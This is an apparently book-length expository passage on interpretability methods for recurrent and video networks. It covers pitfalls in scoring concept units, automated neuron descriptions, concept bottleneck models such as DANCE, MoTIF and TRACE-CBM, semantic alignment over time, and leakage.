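Suppose a layer has 1,000 units and each fires in 100 of 1,000 frames, chosen at random. If 50 of the frames are dog frames, the average unit will fire in 5 of them, but there is about an even chance that the best-matching unit will fire in 13 or more. With only five dog frames, about eight units would fire in at least three of them by luck. Someone who reported only the best-matching unit would seem to have found a dog unit, even though the match was due to chance.

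A researcher can check a match by choosing the unit on one set of videos and scoring it on another. All the frames from a video have to go in the same set, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. At 28 frames per clip, as in the captioning network, 1,000 frames come from only about 36 clips. The researcher can also shuffle the labels between videos many times and record the best score each time, to see how good a match chance alone produces.

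A large enough set of random features may contain some that really do follow the concept, and testing on fresh data can't rule this out. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested this possibility on the language model Gemma-2-2B in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They trained one sparse autoencoder normally and another whose features had to keep random directions, then picked the single feature from each that best predicted a concept such as sentiment or news topic. In one setting, both reached an accuracy of about 0.70, where guessing would give 0.50. They conclude that with so many features (73,728 in each autoencoder), some will match a concept by chance. A high score for the best unit is therefore more convincing when the best unit of a random network scores much lower.

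### Concepts that occur together

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 frames show grass, including 40 of the 50 dog frames. If a unit detects grass and fires in exactly the 100 grass frames, every score for "dog" that uses only activity and labels will be the same as in the table, even though the unit doesn't detect dogs.

To tell whether a unit detects dogs or grass, a researcher has to look at frames that contain only one of the two. The grass unit fires in none of the 10 frames of dogs indoors and in all 60 frames of empty lawns, while a dog unit would do the opposite. Ten frames may come from a single video, so the researcher usually has to collect more clips of dogs indoors. The topics in the captioning network make such concepts even harder to separate, because the topic model groups words that occur in the same descriptions.

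Lamsiyah and colleagues rate the evidence for a label as weak if it consists only of selected examples that activate the unit. They rate it as moderate if the label predicts the unit's activity on new examples with and without the concept, and as stronger if the label also predicts activity on counterexamples and hard negatives, which are examples that resemble the concept but lack it. In text, a unit for plural subjects should respond the same way when the nouns change.

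### Testing only the strongest activations

In many studies, people look at the inputs that activate a unit most and judge whether those inputs fit the label. If the dog unit's 20 strongest firings were all in response to dogs, its precision would appear to be 1.00, even though it is 0.40 over all 100 firings.

This method also favours labels that are too general. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a unit that fires for dogs and cats but not for a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. Every image that activates it shows an animal, so the label "animal" gets the same perfect score as the correct label, "pet". IoU gives "animal" only 0.5 because it also counts the animals that don't activate the unit.

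Sampling frames from the unit's whole range of activation, including frames where it is inactive, solves this problem. Mixing the inputs that activate the unit most with random ones isn't enough. When Oikarinen and colleagues drew half the sample from each group, correlation failed the test with extra labels, and its result on units with known functions dropped from 0.88 to 0.66.

People test only the strongest activations largely because it is cheap. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) makes a fuller test cheaper with importance sampling, in which raters see the most informative inputs more often and the score is adjusted to correct for this. Importance sampling cut the labelling needed by a factor of about 30. Together with the paper's other methods, it lowered the estimated cost of one large study from $108,000 to $720.

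### What changes with sequences

A recurrent unit can respond to a concept earlier or later than the labels mark it. If a dog is visible in frames 5 to 14 and the unit fires in frames 8 to 17, three frames late, its IoU is 0.54. Shifting the labels by three frames would raise it to 1. Researchers can calculate the score for several delays, provided they choose the delay on some videos and test it on others. They should include negative delays for a bidirectional encoder, since its units can respond before the concept appears.

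A unit may also keep firing after an object has left the picture. If the unit fires from frame 5 to the end of the clip, its recall for "dog visible" is 1 but its precision is only 0.42. Both are 1 for the concept "a dog has appeared", so the low precision comes from scoring the unit against the wrong label.

The score also depends on whether it is computed from the cell state or the output. In the earlier sentence about the boy near the cars, the cell state marked the pending subject at all four words, while the output marked it only at the last, so recall is 1 for the cell state and 0.25 for the output.

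A unit can also appear to follow a concept when it only follows position in the sequence. If people in a set of videos usually start dancing near the end, a unit whose activity rises steadily through every clip will correlate with "dance". One check is to score a rule that uses only the frame number. Another is to start the clips at random points, to distinguish a unit that counts frames from one that responds to dancing.

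A prediction based only on a token's position can score highly. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined text snippets on Neuronpedia, a website that stores descriptions of units and features in language models. The snippets are 17 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and in 91% of the snippets that activate a feature, the activity is strongest on the middle token. A rule that predicted 1 for the middle token and 0 for all the others had an average correlation of 0.73 with the real activity. On new snippets that Chen cut at random points, the rule's correlation was 0.003.

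### Scores per frame and per video

The same unit can score well on whole videos and badly on individual frames, or the other way round. Suppose the 1,000 frames come from 40 clips of 25 frames, and ten of the clips show a dog for five frames each. The unit fires in four of those five frames in every dog clip. Its 60 false alarms could all be in the ten dog clips, or there could be two in each of the other 30 clips. The frame scores are the same in both cases. If a clip counts as positive when the unit fires in it at least once, the unit marks only the ten dog clips as positive in the first case, but all 40 clips in the second.

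| | False alarms in dog clips | False alarms in other clips |
|---|---|---|
| F1 per frame | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Precision per clip | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Recall per clip | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F1 per clip | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Correlation from differences between clips | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Correlation from differences within clips | 0.31 | 0.49 |

In the first case, the unit fires in every clip that contains a dog and in no others, but often at the wrong time. In the second, it fires in every clip, so whether it fires doesn't indicate which clips contain dogs.

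The last two rows use a formula that Chen gives for splitting a correlation r over all frames:

r = r_b η η̂ + r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²)

Here r_b is the correlation between the clips' average activity and their average labels, and r_w is the correlation between the frames' deviations from those averages. η² is the share of the activity's variance that lies between clips, and η̂² is the same share for the labels. The two parts add up to an overall correlation of 0.54 in both cases, so the overall correlation alone can't distinguish the two cases.

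Whether to score units per clip or per frame depends on the claim being tested. For the captioning network, scores per clip would test what the interpretive loss trained the units to do, and scores per frame would test whether units detect topics when they appear.

### Automatic descriptions and their scores

The scores described so far require a person to propose a concept and label the data. Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used language models for both tasks. One model reads the texts that activate a unit most and writes a description, such as "legal clauses". Another then uses the description to predict the unit's activity. The score is either the correlation between predicted and real activity or the share of correct guesses about which texts activate the unit. Most of this work concerns transformers, so the reported scores may not hold for recurrent networks. The procedure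 needs only text and activity values, though, so it would also work for an LSTM unit.

Descriptions of single units have generally scored poorly. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) report in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* that only 1,000 of 307,200 neurons scored at least 0.8 out of 1 in OpenAI's original study of GPT-2 XL. They also warn that a high score may reflect the predicting model's skill at spotting patterns rather than the quality of the description.

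*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to describe 100 neurons from each of several small language models, and then to predict from each description which of 20 new examples activated the neuron. Half of the examples did, so guessing would score 0.50. Neurons in ordinary models scored between 0.57 and 0.67, while those in a model limited to eight active neurons per layer at once scored 0.87.

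Using equal numbers of active and silent examples makes such scores look better than they would in ordinary use. For the dog unit, a judge who was given the description "dog" and recognised every dog would be right on 40% of the active frames and 99% of the silent ones. The score would be 0.69, slightly above the best of the ordinary models, even though the unit mostly fires when there is no dog.

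Untrained networks provide a harder test. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the weights of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, then trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activity. In many settings, features from the random models received description scores similar to those from trained models, although the gap was wider for the smaller models. Scores fell almost to chance only when every occurrence of a word received a new random vector.

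The random models' features tended to respond to a single word, such as "trainers" or "papers", and that pattern is easy to describe. Features in the trained models responded to a wider range of words in later layers. A high average score therefore shows the features follow some describable pattern, but that pattern may not come from training. The same comparison would be useful for LSTMs, because an LSTM with random weights also receives information about the current word.

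The random sparse autoencoders lead to a similar conclusion. Korznikov and colleagues report a description score of 0.88 for features that had to stay close to random directions, compared with 0.90 after normal training. But these features could still turn by up to about 37 degrees. When the researchers instead randomly fixed which inputs would activate each feature, only about 30% scored above 0.7.

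Chen found that a simple rule can do well on one common test without reading the description. In this test, a language model sees texts with certain words marked and judges whether those words fit the description. The software that prepares the test usually marks more words in texts that don't activate the feature than in texts that do. A rule that only counted the marks, and knew how many to expect in texts that don't activate the feature, was right 96.9% of the time, with both kinds of text weighted equally. The language models that read the descriptions were right 83.8% of the time.

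This doesn't mean that the language models were counting marks. When Chen removed the difference in marks and reran the only original judge still available, its score hardly changed. The descriptions also carry real information. On the snippets cut at random points, a commercial model's predictions correlated with the real activity at 0.331 when it used the right descriptions, and at 0.013 when Chen shuffled them between features. The results undermine the absolute level of a score, but they don't show that published rankings of features are wrong. Chen recommends reporting each score alongside the best score possible without the description.

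## Networks designed with named concept units

Researchers can choose the concept a unit will stand for and build the network around it, instead of searching a trained network for a unit that matches. A user then knows which unit's value to read or change, but naming the unit doesn't guarantee that its value follows the concept or that the network's output depends on that value.

### A sentiment value in an image captioner

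*Image Captioning at Will* (You, Jin and Luo, 2018) introduced two image captioners that write a positive, neutral or negative caption when a label l is set to 1, 0 or −1, respectively. The idea came from a 2017 finding that a single unit in a trained text model was closely related to sentiment.

In the first design, direct injection, the label is an extra entry in the input of the LSTM decoder at every word. This adds one term to each gate. For the input gate of a single unit:

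iₜ = σ(aₜ + w l)

Here aₜ is the usual weighted sum of the current word and the previous hidden units, w is the learned weight of the label, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. If aₜ is −0.5 and w is 1.5, the gate's value is 0.73 for a positive caption, 0.38 for a neutral one and 0.12 for a negative one.

Most words in a caption have nothing to do with sentiment, which makes this design awkward to train. You et al. cite two training captions for one picture, "an elephant is standing over by some amazing trees" and the same sentence with "scary" in place of "amazing". The first seven words are identical, but direct injection gives them opposite sentiment labels.

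Their second design supplies the label only once, before the first word. A sentiment cell sₜ, which sits beside the ordinary cell state cₜ, then carries it through the sentence:

s₀ = tanh(W e(l) + b)

sₜ = fₜ sₜ₋₁ + iₜ uₜ

hₜ = oₜ (φ(cₜ) + φ(sₜ))

The network learns a list of numbers e(l) for each label. The new content uₜ depends on the current word and the previous hidden units, and φ is a squashing function such as tanh. The sentiment cell uses the same gates as the ordinary cell, so a unit that clears its ordinary cell also clears its sentiment cell. The design fixes the sentiment cell's meaning only at the start, because even a forget gate of 0.9 would reduce the label's contribution to 0.35 of its original size after ten words, while uₜ keeps adding other content.

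To counteract the fading, You and colleagues added a loss that grows when a small classifier can't recover the label from the sentiment cell at the end of the caption. For direct injection, they applied a similar loss to the hidden units at every word. Both losses, like the interpretive loss, depend on a whole vector and don't favor any single unit.

The two captioners trained on about 414,000 neutral captions, 2,380 positive ones and 2,039 negative ones. Both did better than SentiCap, an earlier system that combined two recurrent networks.

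| Captioner | BLEU-4, positive | BLEU-4, negative | METEOR, positive | METEOR, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sentiment label | 0.107 | 0.098 | 0.153 | 0.150 |
| SentiCap | 0.108 | 0.131 | 0.168 | 0.168 |
| Direct injection | 0.116 | 0.146 | 0.172 | 0.171 |
| Sentiment cell | 0.123 | 0.148 | 0.169 | 0.170 |

You et al. also flipped the label while keeping the image the same, which tests more directly whether the label controls the caption. They counted the captions that contained a word with the requested sentiment.

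| Requested sentiment | Test images | Direct injection | Sentiment cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive set | 82.8% | 77.7% |
| Positive | Negative set | 75.5% | 76.3% |
| Negative | Negative set | 84.5% | 62.8% |
| Negative | Positive set | 81.9% | 58.8% |

The captions clearly depend on the label in both designs. The sentiment cell is almost as effective as direct injection for positive captions, but more than 20 percentage points worse for negative ones. You et al. suggest that the signal may weaken as it passes through the sentence, though this alone doesn't explain why the gap is so much larger for negative captions. The measure is also lenient, because a caption that calls a placid horse "crazy" counts as a match.

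In direct injection, the user sets the named value as an input, so its meaning is certain. The experiment does not show whether any of the LSTM's 512 hidden units individually represents sentiment.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Guiding the Flowing of Semantics*, named groups of units instead. Their video captioner has 17 small convolutional modules, one for each part of speech. An LSTM predicts the next word's part of speech, and the network multiplies each module's output by the probability of that module's part of speech. If the next word is probably a noun, the decoder mainly receives the noun module's output.

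On the YouTube clips that Dong and colleagues also used, this guidance raised BLEU-4 from 0.494 to 0.501 and METEOR from 0.325 to 0.329. Human raters compared 150 samples and preferred the guided captions in 33%, the unguided ones in 25%, and neither in the rest. The names determine when the decoder uses a module but don't restrict what the module contains. The noun module could also carry information about actions, since an action often helps to identify the object. Xiao and colleagues plot the modules' activity but don't report switching off the noun module to see whether the nouns in the captions change.

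### Concept bottleneck models

In these captioners, most of the information reaches the output through units without names. A concept bottleneck model, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, removes that route. It first computes a list of concept values c from the input x, and then computes the output y from those values alone:

P(y, c | x) = P(y | c) P(c | x)

The factor P(y | c) doesn't contain x, so the input can affect the output only through the concepts. In the captioning network of Dong and colleagues, by contrast, the topic scores were a side branch that the decoder never used.

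The output is often a weighted sum of the concept values, which makes each concept's contribution easy to calculate. Suppose the score for "bench press" is 2.0 × bench + 1.5 × lifting − 1.0 × running track. A clip with values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 gets a score of 1.8 + 1.2 − 0.1 = 2.9. If a user sets "bench" to zero, the score drops to 1.1.

Any concept with a nonzero weight therefore affects the output by design, but whether the value called "bench" tracks the presence of benches depends on how the first stage obtains its values.

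### Concept bottlenecks for video

*Disentangled Concepts Speak Louder Than Words* (Lee, Lee et al., 2025) presents DANCE, which recognises actions in video from concepts for movements, objects and scenes. For the object and scene concepts, Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4o what usually appears with each action, then used a vision-language model to score how well each phrase fitted each training video. Movements are hard to put into words, so each motion concept is a cluster of similar sequences of body poses, and users see a typical sequence from the cluster.

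In a user study, participants rated how well a concept matched the movements in six video clips. The pose concepts averaged 4.3 out of 5, compared with 2.3 for GPT-4o's verbal descriptions of movements. The clips were the top six among those where the concept was more active than any other, so the ratings don't measure how often the concept is active without the movement.

The bottleneck had little effect on accuracy. DANCE did better than the same video network without concepts on KTH (91.1% against 89.7%) and Penn Action (98.1% against 97.8%), but worse on UCF-101 (87.5% against 88.4%) and HAA-100 (70.7% against 73.5%).

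Lee and colleagues also used the concepts to repair the classifier without retraining it. On test videos with altered backgrounds, they found that a relevant motion concept was active during volleyball spikes but had a weight of zero for that action. Setting the weight to 1 corrected 98 errors and introduced one.

DANCE gives each concept one value per video. *Concepts in Motion* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) introduces MoTIF, a transformer rather than a recurrent network, which divides the video into short windows and gives each concept a value in every window. Ordinary attention would mix the concepts, so MoTIF computes attention separately for each one. The value for "bagel" in one window can depend on the values for "bagel" in other windows, but "bread" can affect it only through a rescaling step that all the concepts share.

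Keeping the concepts separate makes their contributions easier to trace but can reduce accuracy. Letting them mix raised accuracy by up to 10.1 percentage points on Something-Something V2, a dataset of actions such as "putting something onto something". With separate concepts, MoTIF reached at most 40.4% on this dataset using a fixed video encoder, and 44.8% after Knab and colleagues fine-tuned an encoder for the task. VideoMAE V2, a leading model without named concepts, reached 76.8%. The scores were much closer on UCF101, 98.0% for MoTIF and 99.6% for VideoMAE V2, because objects and backgrounds there reveal much more about the action.

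Knab and colleagues tested whether MoTIF depends on particular concepts by setting the four most influential ones to zero throughout each video. Only 2.8% of predictions stayed the same on Breakfast, a dataset of people preparing food, and 14.2% on HMDB51, a dataset of human actions. When they set four random concepts to zero instead, more than 90% stayed the same on both datasets.

Manually editing at most four concepts also corrected 80% of a sample of 30 errors on Breakfast and 83% on HMDB51. These were favorable cases, because the right answer was already among the model's top five predictions.

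The order of events mattered much less than which concepts were present. Shuffling the windows lowered accuracy from 87.3% to between 85.2% and 86.6% on Breakfast, and from 30.0% to about 27% on Something-Something V2. MoTIF can use order when the task requires it. On artificial sequences that differed only in order, shuffling reduced its accuracy from 87.0% to 21.1%, which is about chance.

### A recurrent state made of named concepts

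*Intervenable Concept Dynamics for Video Activity Forecasting* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) introduced TRACE-CBM, a model that forecasts what a person will do next. It receives five windows of 32 frames each and predicts the activity in each of the next three windows. Like an LSTM, it updates a fixed-length list of numbers step by step. Each of the 128 numbers has a name, such as "filled mug" or "coffee grinder".

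The vision-language model Qwen3.5 generates short phrases as candidate names from frames of the training videos. The procedure discards duplicates, phrases that copy the name of an activity, and phrases that Qwen detects in fewer than two videos.

To obtain the concept values for an observed window, a fixed vision-language encoder converts both the window and each phrase into vectors. The similarity of the two vectors, after standardisation, is the raw score q. The model converts it into a value between 0 and 1:

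z = σ(s(q − τ))

It learns a threshold τ and a scale s for every concept. With a raw score of 1.2, a threshold of 0.2 and a scale of 2, the value would be 0.88.

The model then forecasts the concept values for the next window from the current ones. In simplified form, the rule for concept j is:

zⱼ(t+1) = σ( logit zⱼ(t) + Σᵢ aᵢⱼ zᵢ(t) + Σₖ bₖⱼ pₖ(t) )

The logit, log(z / (1 − z)), is the inverse of σ, so a concept keeps its value when both sums are zero. The weight aᵢⱼ is the influence of concept i on concept j, pₖ is the predicted probability of activity k, and bₖⱼ is that activity's influence on concept j. The full model has separate weights for influences within a window and between windows, and keeps only the strongest weights of each kind. It also uses activity predictions from the last three windows.

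Suppose "filled mug" has a value of 0.5, so its logit is 0. If "milk carton" has a value of 0.8 and a weight of 1, it adds 0.8. If "pour milk" has a probability of 0.6 and a weight of 0.5, it adds 0.3. The next value of "filled mug" is σ(1.1), or about 0.75, and the model uses this value in the following step.

A linear readout computes the activity probabilities from the logits of the concept values. It uses the same weights for observed and forecast windows, so editing a concept value has the same direct effect on the readout in both.

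Training penalises wrong activity predictions. It also penalises differences between the forecast concept values and those the model computes from the actual later frames. A third penalty pushes the readout weights towards zero. Without it, each activity would depend on the equivalent of 81 to 83 concepts instead of about 30 to 43.

### Accuracy of the forecasts

Knab and colleagues tested TRACE-CBM on Breakfast, MPII Cooking 2, and BARISTA, which shows people preparing drinks. They compared it with black-box models that received the same video features but had no named concepts. The table gives the accuracy of forecasts three windows ahead.

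| Test windows and method | BARISTA | Breakfast | MPII Cooking 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All windows: TRACE-CBM | 67.4% | 42.9% | 38.7% |
| All windows: TRACE-CBM without concept updates | 66.0% | 42.9% | 38.2% |
| All windows: repeating the true current activity | 62.4% | 75.0% | 57.3% |
| Windows with a labelled activity: TRACE-CBM | 25.0% | 44.3% | 36.4% |
| Windows with a labelled activity: best black-box model | 32.6% | 46.0% | 38.0% |
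| Windows where the activity changes: TRACE-CBM | 21.0% | 16.1% | 16.3% |
| Windows where the activity changes: best black-box model | 30.7% | 18.2% | 19.3% |

TRACE-CBM performs close to the black-box models on Breakfast and MPII Cooking 2 but clearly worse on BARISTA. Its overall accuracy on BARISTA is also inflated, because a model that always predicted "no activity" would be right on the 64.7% of target windows that have no labelled activity.

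Predicting that the current activity will continue works very well because people often keep doing the same thing. This method has an advantage over TRACE-CBM because it uses the true current activity, which TRACE-CBM recognises only about half the time on Breakfast and MPII Cooking 2. Knab and colleagues acknowledge that the method beats their model one and two windows ahead, but in their results it also does so three windows ahead on these two datasets.

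The recurrent updates add very little accuracy. A version trained without them, which copies the last observed concept values into every future window, did just as well on Breakfast and at most 1.4 points worse on the other datasets. After 50 windows of updates, more than half of the concept values are close to 0 or 1, and the forecasts are worse than repeating the last activity.

### Editing the forecasts

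The main argument for TRACE-CBM is that users can edit it by correcting named concept values, which a black-box model lacks. Knab and colleagues tested this on 30 wrong and 30 correct forecasts per dataset in each of three training runs. For each forecast, they replaced up to five concept values in the next window with values computed from the actual future frames. They used the true future activity to choose which concepts to replace.

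These edits corrected 25.6% of the wrong forecasts on BARISTA, 25.6% on Breakfast and 34.4% on MPII Cooking 2, and made none of the correct ones wrong. But no user would have this information when making a forecast. A later comparison, with five training runs for most methods, shows how much the result depends on having that information.

| Information available and edits made | BARISTA | Breakfast | MPII Cooking 2 |
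|---|---|---|---|
| Observed concepts; five concept edits | 2.7% | 1.3% | 4.0% |
| Observed frames and model state; Qwen makes five concept edits | 10.0% | 13.3% | 12.2% |
| True current activity; one activity edit | 3.3% | 35.3% | 23.3% |
| True current and next two activities; three activity edits | 8.0% | 63.3% | 46.0% |
| True future concepts and activity; five concept edits | 20.0% | 30.7% | 28.0% |

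Each figure is the share of wrong forecasts that an edit corrected. An activity edit sets the probability of an activity to 0.9, which influences later concept values. Confirming the current activity is the most realistic of the successful edits, since a person watching the video could do it. Knowing the next two activities comes close to knowing the answer, because the third is often the same.

In the second row, a newer Qwen model received the last observed frames and the state of TRACE-CBM, then chose among edits to ten concepts. Its edits corrected some forecasts, but overall they lowered the probability of the true activity by 2.9 points on BARISTA, 13.0 on Breakfast and 9.0 on MPII Cooking 2. Edits in random order lowered it by 4.8, 13.7 and 13.0 points, so Qwen's choices were only slightly better than random ones.

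Qwen did much better when the researchers gave it the true future activity and the effect of every possible edit. Choosing one edit at a time, it then corrected 58% to 76% of the wrong forecasts, about twice as many as were corrected by inserting the actual future concept values. Qwen could switch a concept fully on or off whether or not it was present in the scene, so the edits that best repair a forecast need not describe the scene accurately. A user who corrects only the concepts that are wrong may therefore repair fewer forecasts.

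The sparse connections between concepts seem to make editing easier. In a model with the same number of trainable weights but connections among all the concepts, the edits based on the true future corrected only 1.7% to 6.9% of wrong forecasts and spoiled 2.2% to 3.1% of correct ones. The individual connections are less informative, since different training runs shared only about 5% to 12% of them and reversing the five strongest barely changed the forecasts.

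### Whether the names fit the values

To check whether the concept values matched their names, Knab and colleagues used another vision-language model, Gemma, to label which concepts were visible in the frames. They calculated the AUC of the concept values against these labels, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For observed windows, it was 0.53 on BARISTA, 0.64 on Breakfast and 0.58 on MPII Cooking 2. For forecasts three windows ahead, it was 0.54, 0.65 and 0.59.

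Gemma's mistakes may explain part of these low scores. One of the researchers labelled 240 cases without seeing the model's values, and with these labels the AUC was 0.75 for observed windows and 0.77 for forecasts three windows ahead. Gemma's judgments reached only 0.69 against the same labels. The higher figures are rough estimates because they rest on a single annotator and few cases.

Knab and colleagues conclude that the forecast values fit their names as well as the observed values do. This seems right, but neither set of values fits its names closely. A person who reads "filled mug: 0.8" can't safely assume that a filled mug is in view. The problem starts with the similarity scores, before any recurrent update, so a better update rule wouldn't fix it.

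### Semantic alignment over time

De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, set out what a sequence model would need for its internal values to match human concepts. Their example is an engineer who monitors a machine's temperature and thinks in terms of overheating, accumulated thermal stress and wear. A network might predict a failure correctly from hidden units that correspond to none of these. They call this mismatch semantic opacity, and distinguish it from structural opacity, which is difficulty in understanding the computation itself. Giovanni De Felice also co-wrote the TRACE-CBM paper.

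Their definition of semantic alignment has two conditions for concepts. Let A be a concept that describes the system up to now, such as overheating, and B one that the engineer wants to forecast, such as thermal stress. U is the value the network computes from the observations, and Z is the value it carries forward. At every time t:

P(Uₜ = Aₜ | x₀, …, xₜ) = 1

P(Zₜ₊₁ = Bₜ₊₁ | x₀, …, xₜ) = 1

The first condition requires the network to identify the current value correctly. The second requires that value to keep its meaning as the state evolves, a requirement that doesn't apply to models of single images. De Felice and colleagues warn that if the second condition isn't met, the match could decay exponentially. If each update preserved 95% of the match, only 36% would remain after 20 updates.

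They also require mechanisms, the rules by which one concept influences another, to satisfy whatever constraints the user knows to be true. In the example, a function g computes the next value of thermal stress from the current one, and they suggest making g non-decreasing because heat damage is irreversible. Irreversibility requires g(s) to be at least s. If non-decreasing means only that g increases with its input, it doesn't guarantee this, since g(s) = 0.5s meets the condition but halves the stress at every step.

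They propose training such a model by penalising errors in the final output, the current concepts and the forecast concepts, using correct labels for both sets of concepts. TRACE-CBM also penalises errors in forecast concepts, but the targets are the model's own later similarity scores. This penalty can keep a value consistent over time even if the value never matched its name. Removing it changed the accuracy of forecasts three windows ahead by no more than 0.2 points, and Knab and colleagues don't report whether the names fitted less well without it.

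The definition requires equality with probability 1, which no model in this section achieves. It also doesn't measure how close a model comes. To rank these models, researchers still need scores such as correlation or F1, calculated separately for observed and forecast values.

### The case against explaining a network after training

De Felice and colleagues argue that analysing a finished network addresses the wrong kind of opacity. It can expose the network's computations, but users still have to translate these into their own concepts, and there may be no good translation. Training may produce a unit that matches a concept, but nothing in the architecture guarantees it. They also argue that an explanation can't be guaranteed to show what the network uses, because the explanation is a different model from the one that makes the prediction. They accept that such analysis can reveal biases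 in the data and suggest concepts for a later model.

The last argument is strong against methods that imitate a network with a simpler one, but weaker against ablation, which runs the original network with one unit changed and measures the effect directly. Naming units in advance doesn't remove the need for such tests, as the AUC scores of TRACE-CBM show. The better argument for naming them in advance is that users know which values they can edit, and training can be set up to make those edits work.

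One objection is that building in concepts reduces accuracy. De Felice and colleagues reply that concept bottlenecks have matched black-box models, and that black-box models' benchmark gains may partly reflect overfitting. The results for DANCE support this reply, but those for MoTIF on Something-Something V2 do not. Any loss of accuracy seems to depend on whether the chosen concepts capture the information the task requires. A list of objects and movements may be enough to recognise a bench press but not to distinguish scooping something up from pretending to.

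When the list of concepts is incomplete, De Felice and colleagues suggest adding a residual path, an unnamed route from the input to the output. This can restore accuracy, but editing the concepts then has less effect because some information bypasses them. They describe controlling this in sequence models as an open problem.

Another objection is the amount of work needed to label every concept at every time step. They reply that language models can propose and label concepts, that labels for every few time steps may be enough, and that known relations between concepts can replace some of the labels. They also cite Steerling-8B, a language model with built-in concepts, which reportedly matches models trained on 2 to 16 times as much data. TRACE-CBM shows the risk of automatic labels. It needed no human annotation, but its concept values matched their names only loosely.

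*Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (Abeywickrama, Eldele and colleagues, 2026) presents ConceptTime, which uses no concept labels. A forecasting model first learns to predict the next measurement in a signal. ConceptTime then divides the signal where the predictions are most wrong and groups similar segments into 8, 16 or 32 concepts. A classifier uses only the sequence of concepts, and in one test it recognised epileptic seizures with nearly 98% accuracy after training on 1% of the class labels. The design ensures that the classifier uses these concepts, but people name them only after the model has found them. Researchers must then check whether the concepts match anything a doctor would recognise, as they must with the units of an ordinary network.

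### Leakage

Even a concept value that seems to fit its name can carry extra information. This is called leakage. Suppose a model has to distinguish pouring milk from pouring coffee, and "cup" is its only concept. Every video shows a cup, so the concept should be useless here. But because training rewards correct answers, the model may learn to give "cup" a value of 0.9 in milk videos and 0.7 in coffee videos. A readout that predicts milk above 0.8 and coffee below would then always be right.

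Both values look reasonable to a user, since both indicate that a cup is present. But if the user sees the cup in a coffee video and raises the cup value from 0.7 to 1, the prediction changes to milk, so a more accurate concept value produces a wrong answer. High accuracy in a concept bottleneck model is therefore weak evidence that its concepts contain the information required for the task.

One check for leakage is to round the values to 0 or 1 before the readout. In this example both values become 1, and accuracy falls to chance. Rounding can also discard legitimate information, such as how full a cup is, so a drop in accuracy doesn't always indicate leakage. Replacing the values with human labels is a better test when they exist.

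Some training methods allow less leakage. DANCE fixes its concept layer before it trains the classifier, so the classifier's errors can't change the concept values. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe ConceptTime as immune to leakage because it forms its concepts without class labels. This prevents the kind of leakage in the milk example, where the labels shape the concept values, but a value can still carry information beyond what its name suggests. For example, a fixed encoder might give "cup" higher scores in milk videos because cups and milk often appear together in its own training data, and a classifier could use the difference.

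TRACE-CBM has a direct route for leakage because its predicted activities feed back into the concept values. If the model predicts "pour milk", the value for "filled mug" can rise even though the mug hasn't changed, and the readout then uses the higher value to predict the next activity. Removing this feedback lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points, so the forecasts don't seem to depend on it much. Knab and colleagues checked the concept names for resemblance to activities, and an automated test flagged between 1.6% and 7.8% of them as possibly ambiguous or too close to the answer. This check covers only the names, and detecting extra information in the values would require human labels for the concepts, which they say would allow a more thorough test of leakage.

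## Concept units found in networks trained without concept labels

Researchers can train a network only on its task, without assigning concepts to its units in advance, and then search for units that happen to match a concept. A researcher who searches hundreds of units risks picking out a few striking ones and leaving the rest unexplained.

### Units that follow quotations, brackets and line length

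Karpathy and colleagues trained their networks on two texts, Tolstoy's *War and Peace* (about 3.3 million characters) and source code from the Linux kernel (about 6.2 million). To examine a unit, they coloured each character by the unit's cell state, from red for strongly negative to blue for strongly positive. Besides the units for quotations and line length, they found some that switched on inside comments in the code or inside the brackets after "if". Another became more active as the indentation deepened.

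The quotation unit stayed active through a passage of about 230 characters, although training passed error signals back through only 100. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that the unit first developed on short quotations and generalised to longer ones. This supports labelling it a quotation unit, because a unit that had only learned how long a typical quotation lasts would probably have become inactive too early.

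The networks' predictions also suggest that they track line length. Line breaks in *War and Peace* come about every 70 characters, so a model that uses only the last 20 characters usually can't tell how long the current line is. The LSTM predicted line breaks much better than such a model, so it must carry some information about line length. But units other than the one in the coloured passage could also hold that information. Karpathy and colleagues didn't test this by ablating the unit. Other researchers later did ablate units for sentiment and grammatical number.

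A coloured passage shows an association over only a few hundred characters. It doesn't show how often the quotation unit switches on elsewhere in the book when nobody is speaking. The paper gives no F1 or similar score, and it doesn't report what share of the units could be interpreted. Karpathy roughly estimated that share at 5% for networks of this kind, or about 26 units in a layer of 512. The published examples show that interpretable units exist, but they are not typical of the network's units.

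### Tests with a known answer

Artificial text makes it easier to check a label because the researcher knows exactly what the network has to track. In *LSTMVis*, Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) tested their program for exploring hidden units on an LSTM trained to predict the next character of such text. The LSTM had two layers of 300 units. The text contained brackets nested up to four levels deep and digits that gave the current level, as in "(1(22)1)0".

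A user of LSTMVis selects a stretch of text and sets a threshold. The program finds the units whose activations stay above the threshold throughout the stretch, then searches the data for other stretches that activate the same units. If the selected text activates units 12, 40 and 77, the program ranks a stretch that activates all three above one that activates only two.

Strobelt and colleagues selected the start of a level-four bracket, and the program returned other level-four stretches of various lengths. The units were also active at an empty pair of brackets, so they weren't just detecting the digit 4. The test shows that the program can recover a structure known to be in the text, but not that one unit stands for each level, since several units covered level four and the researchers didn't score them separately.

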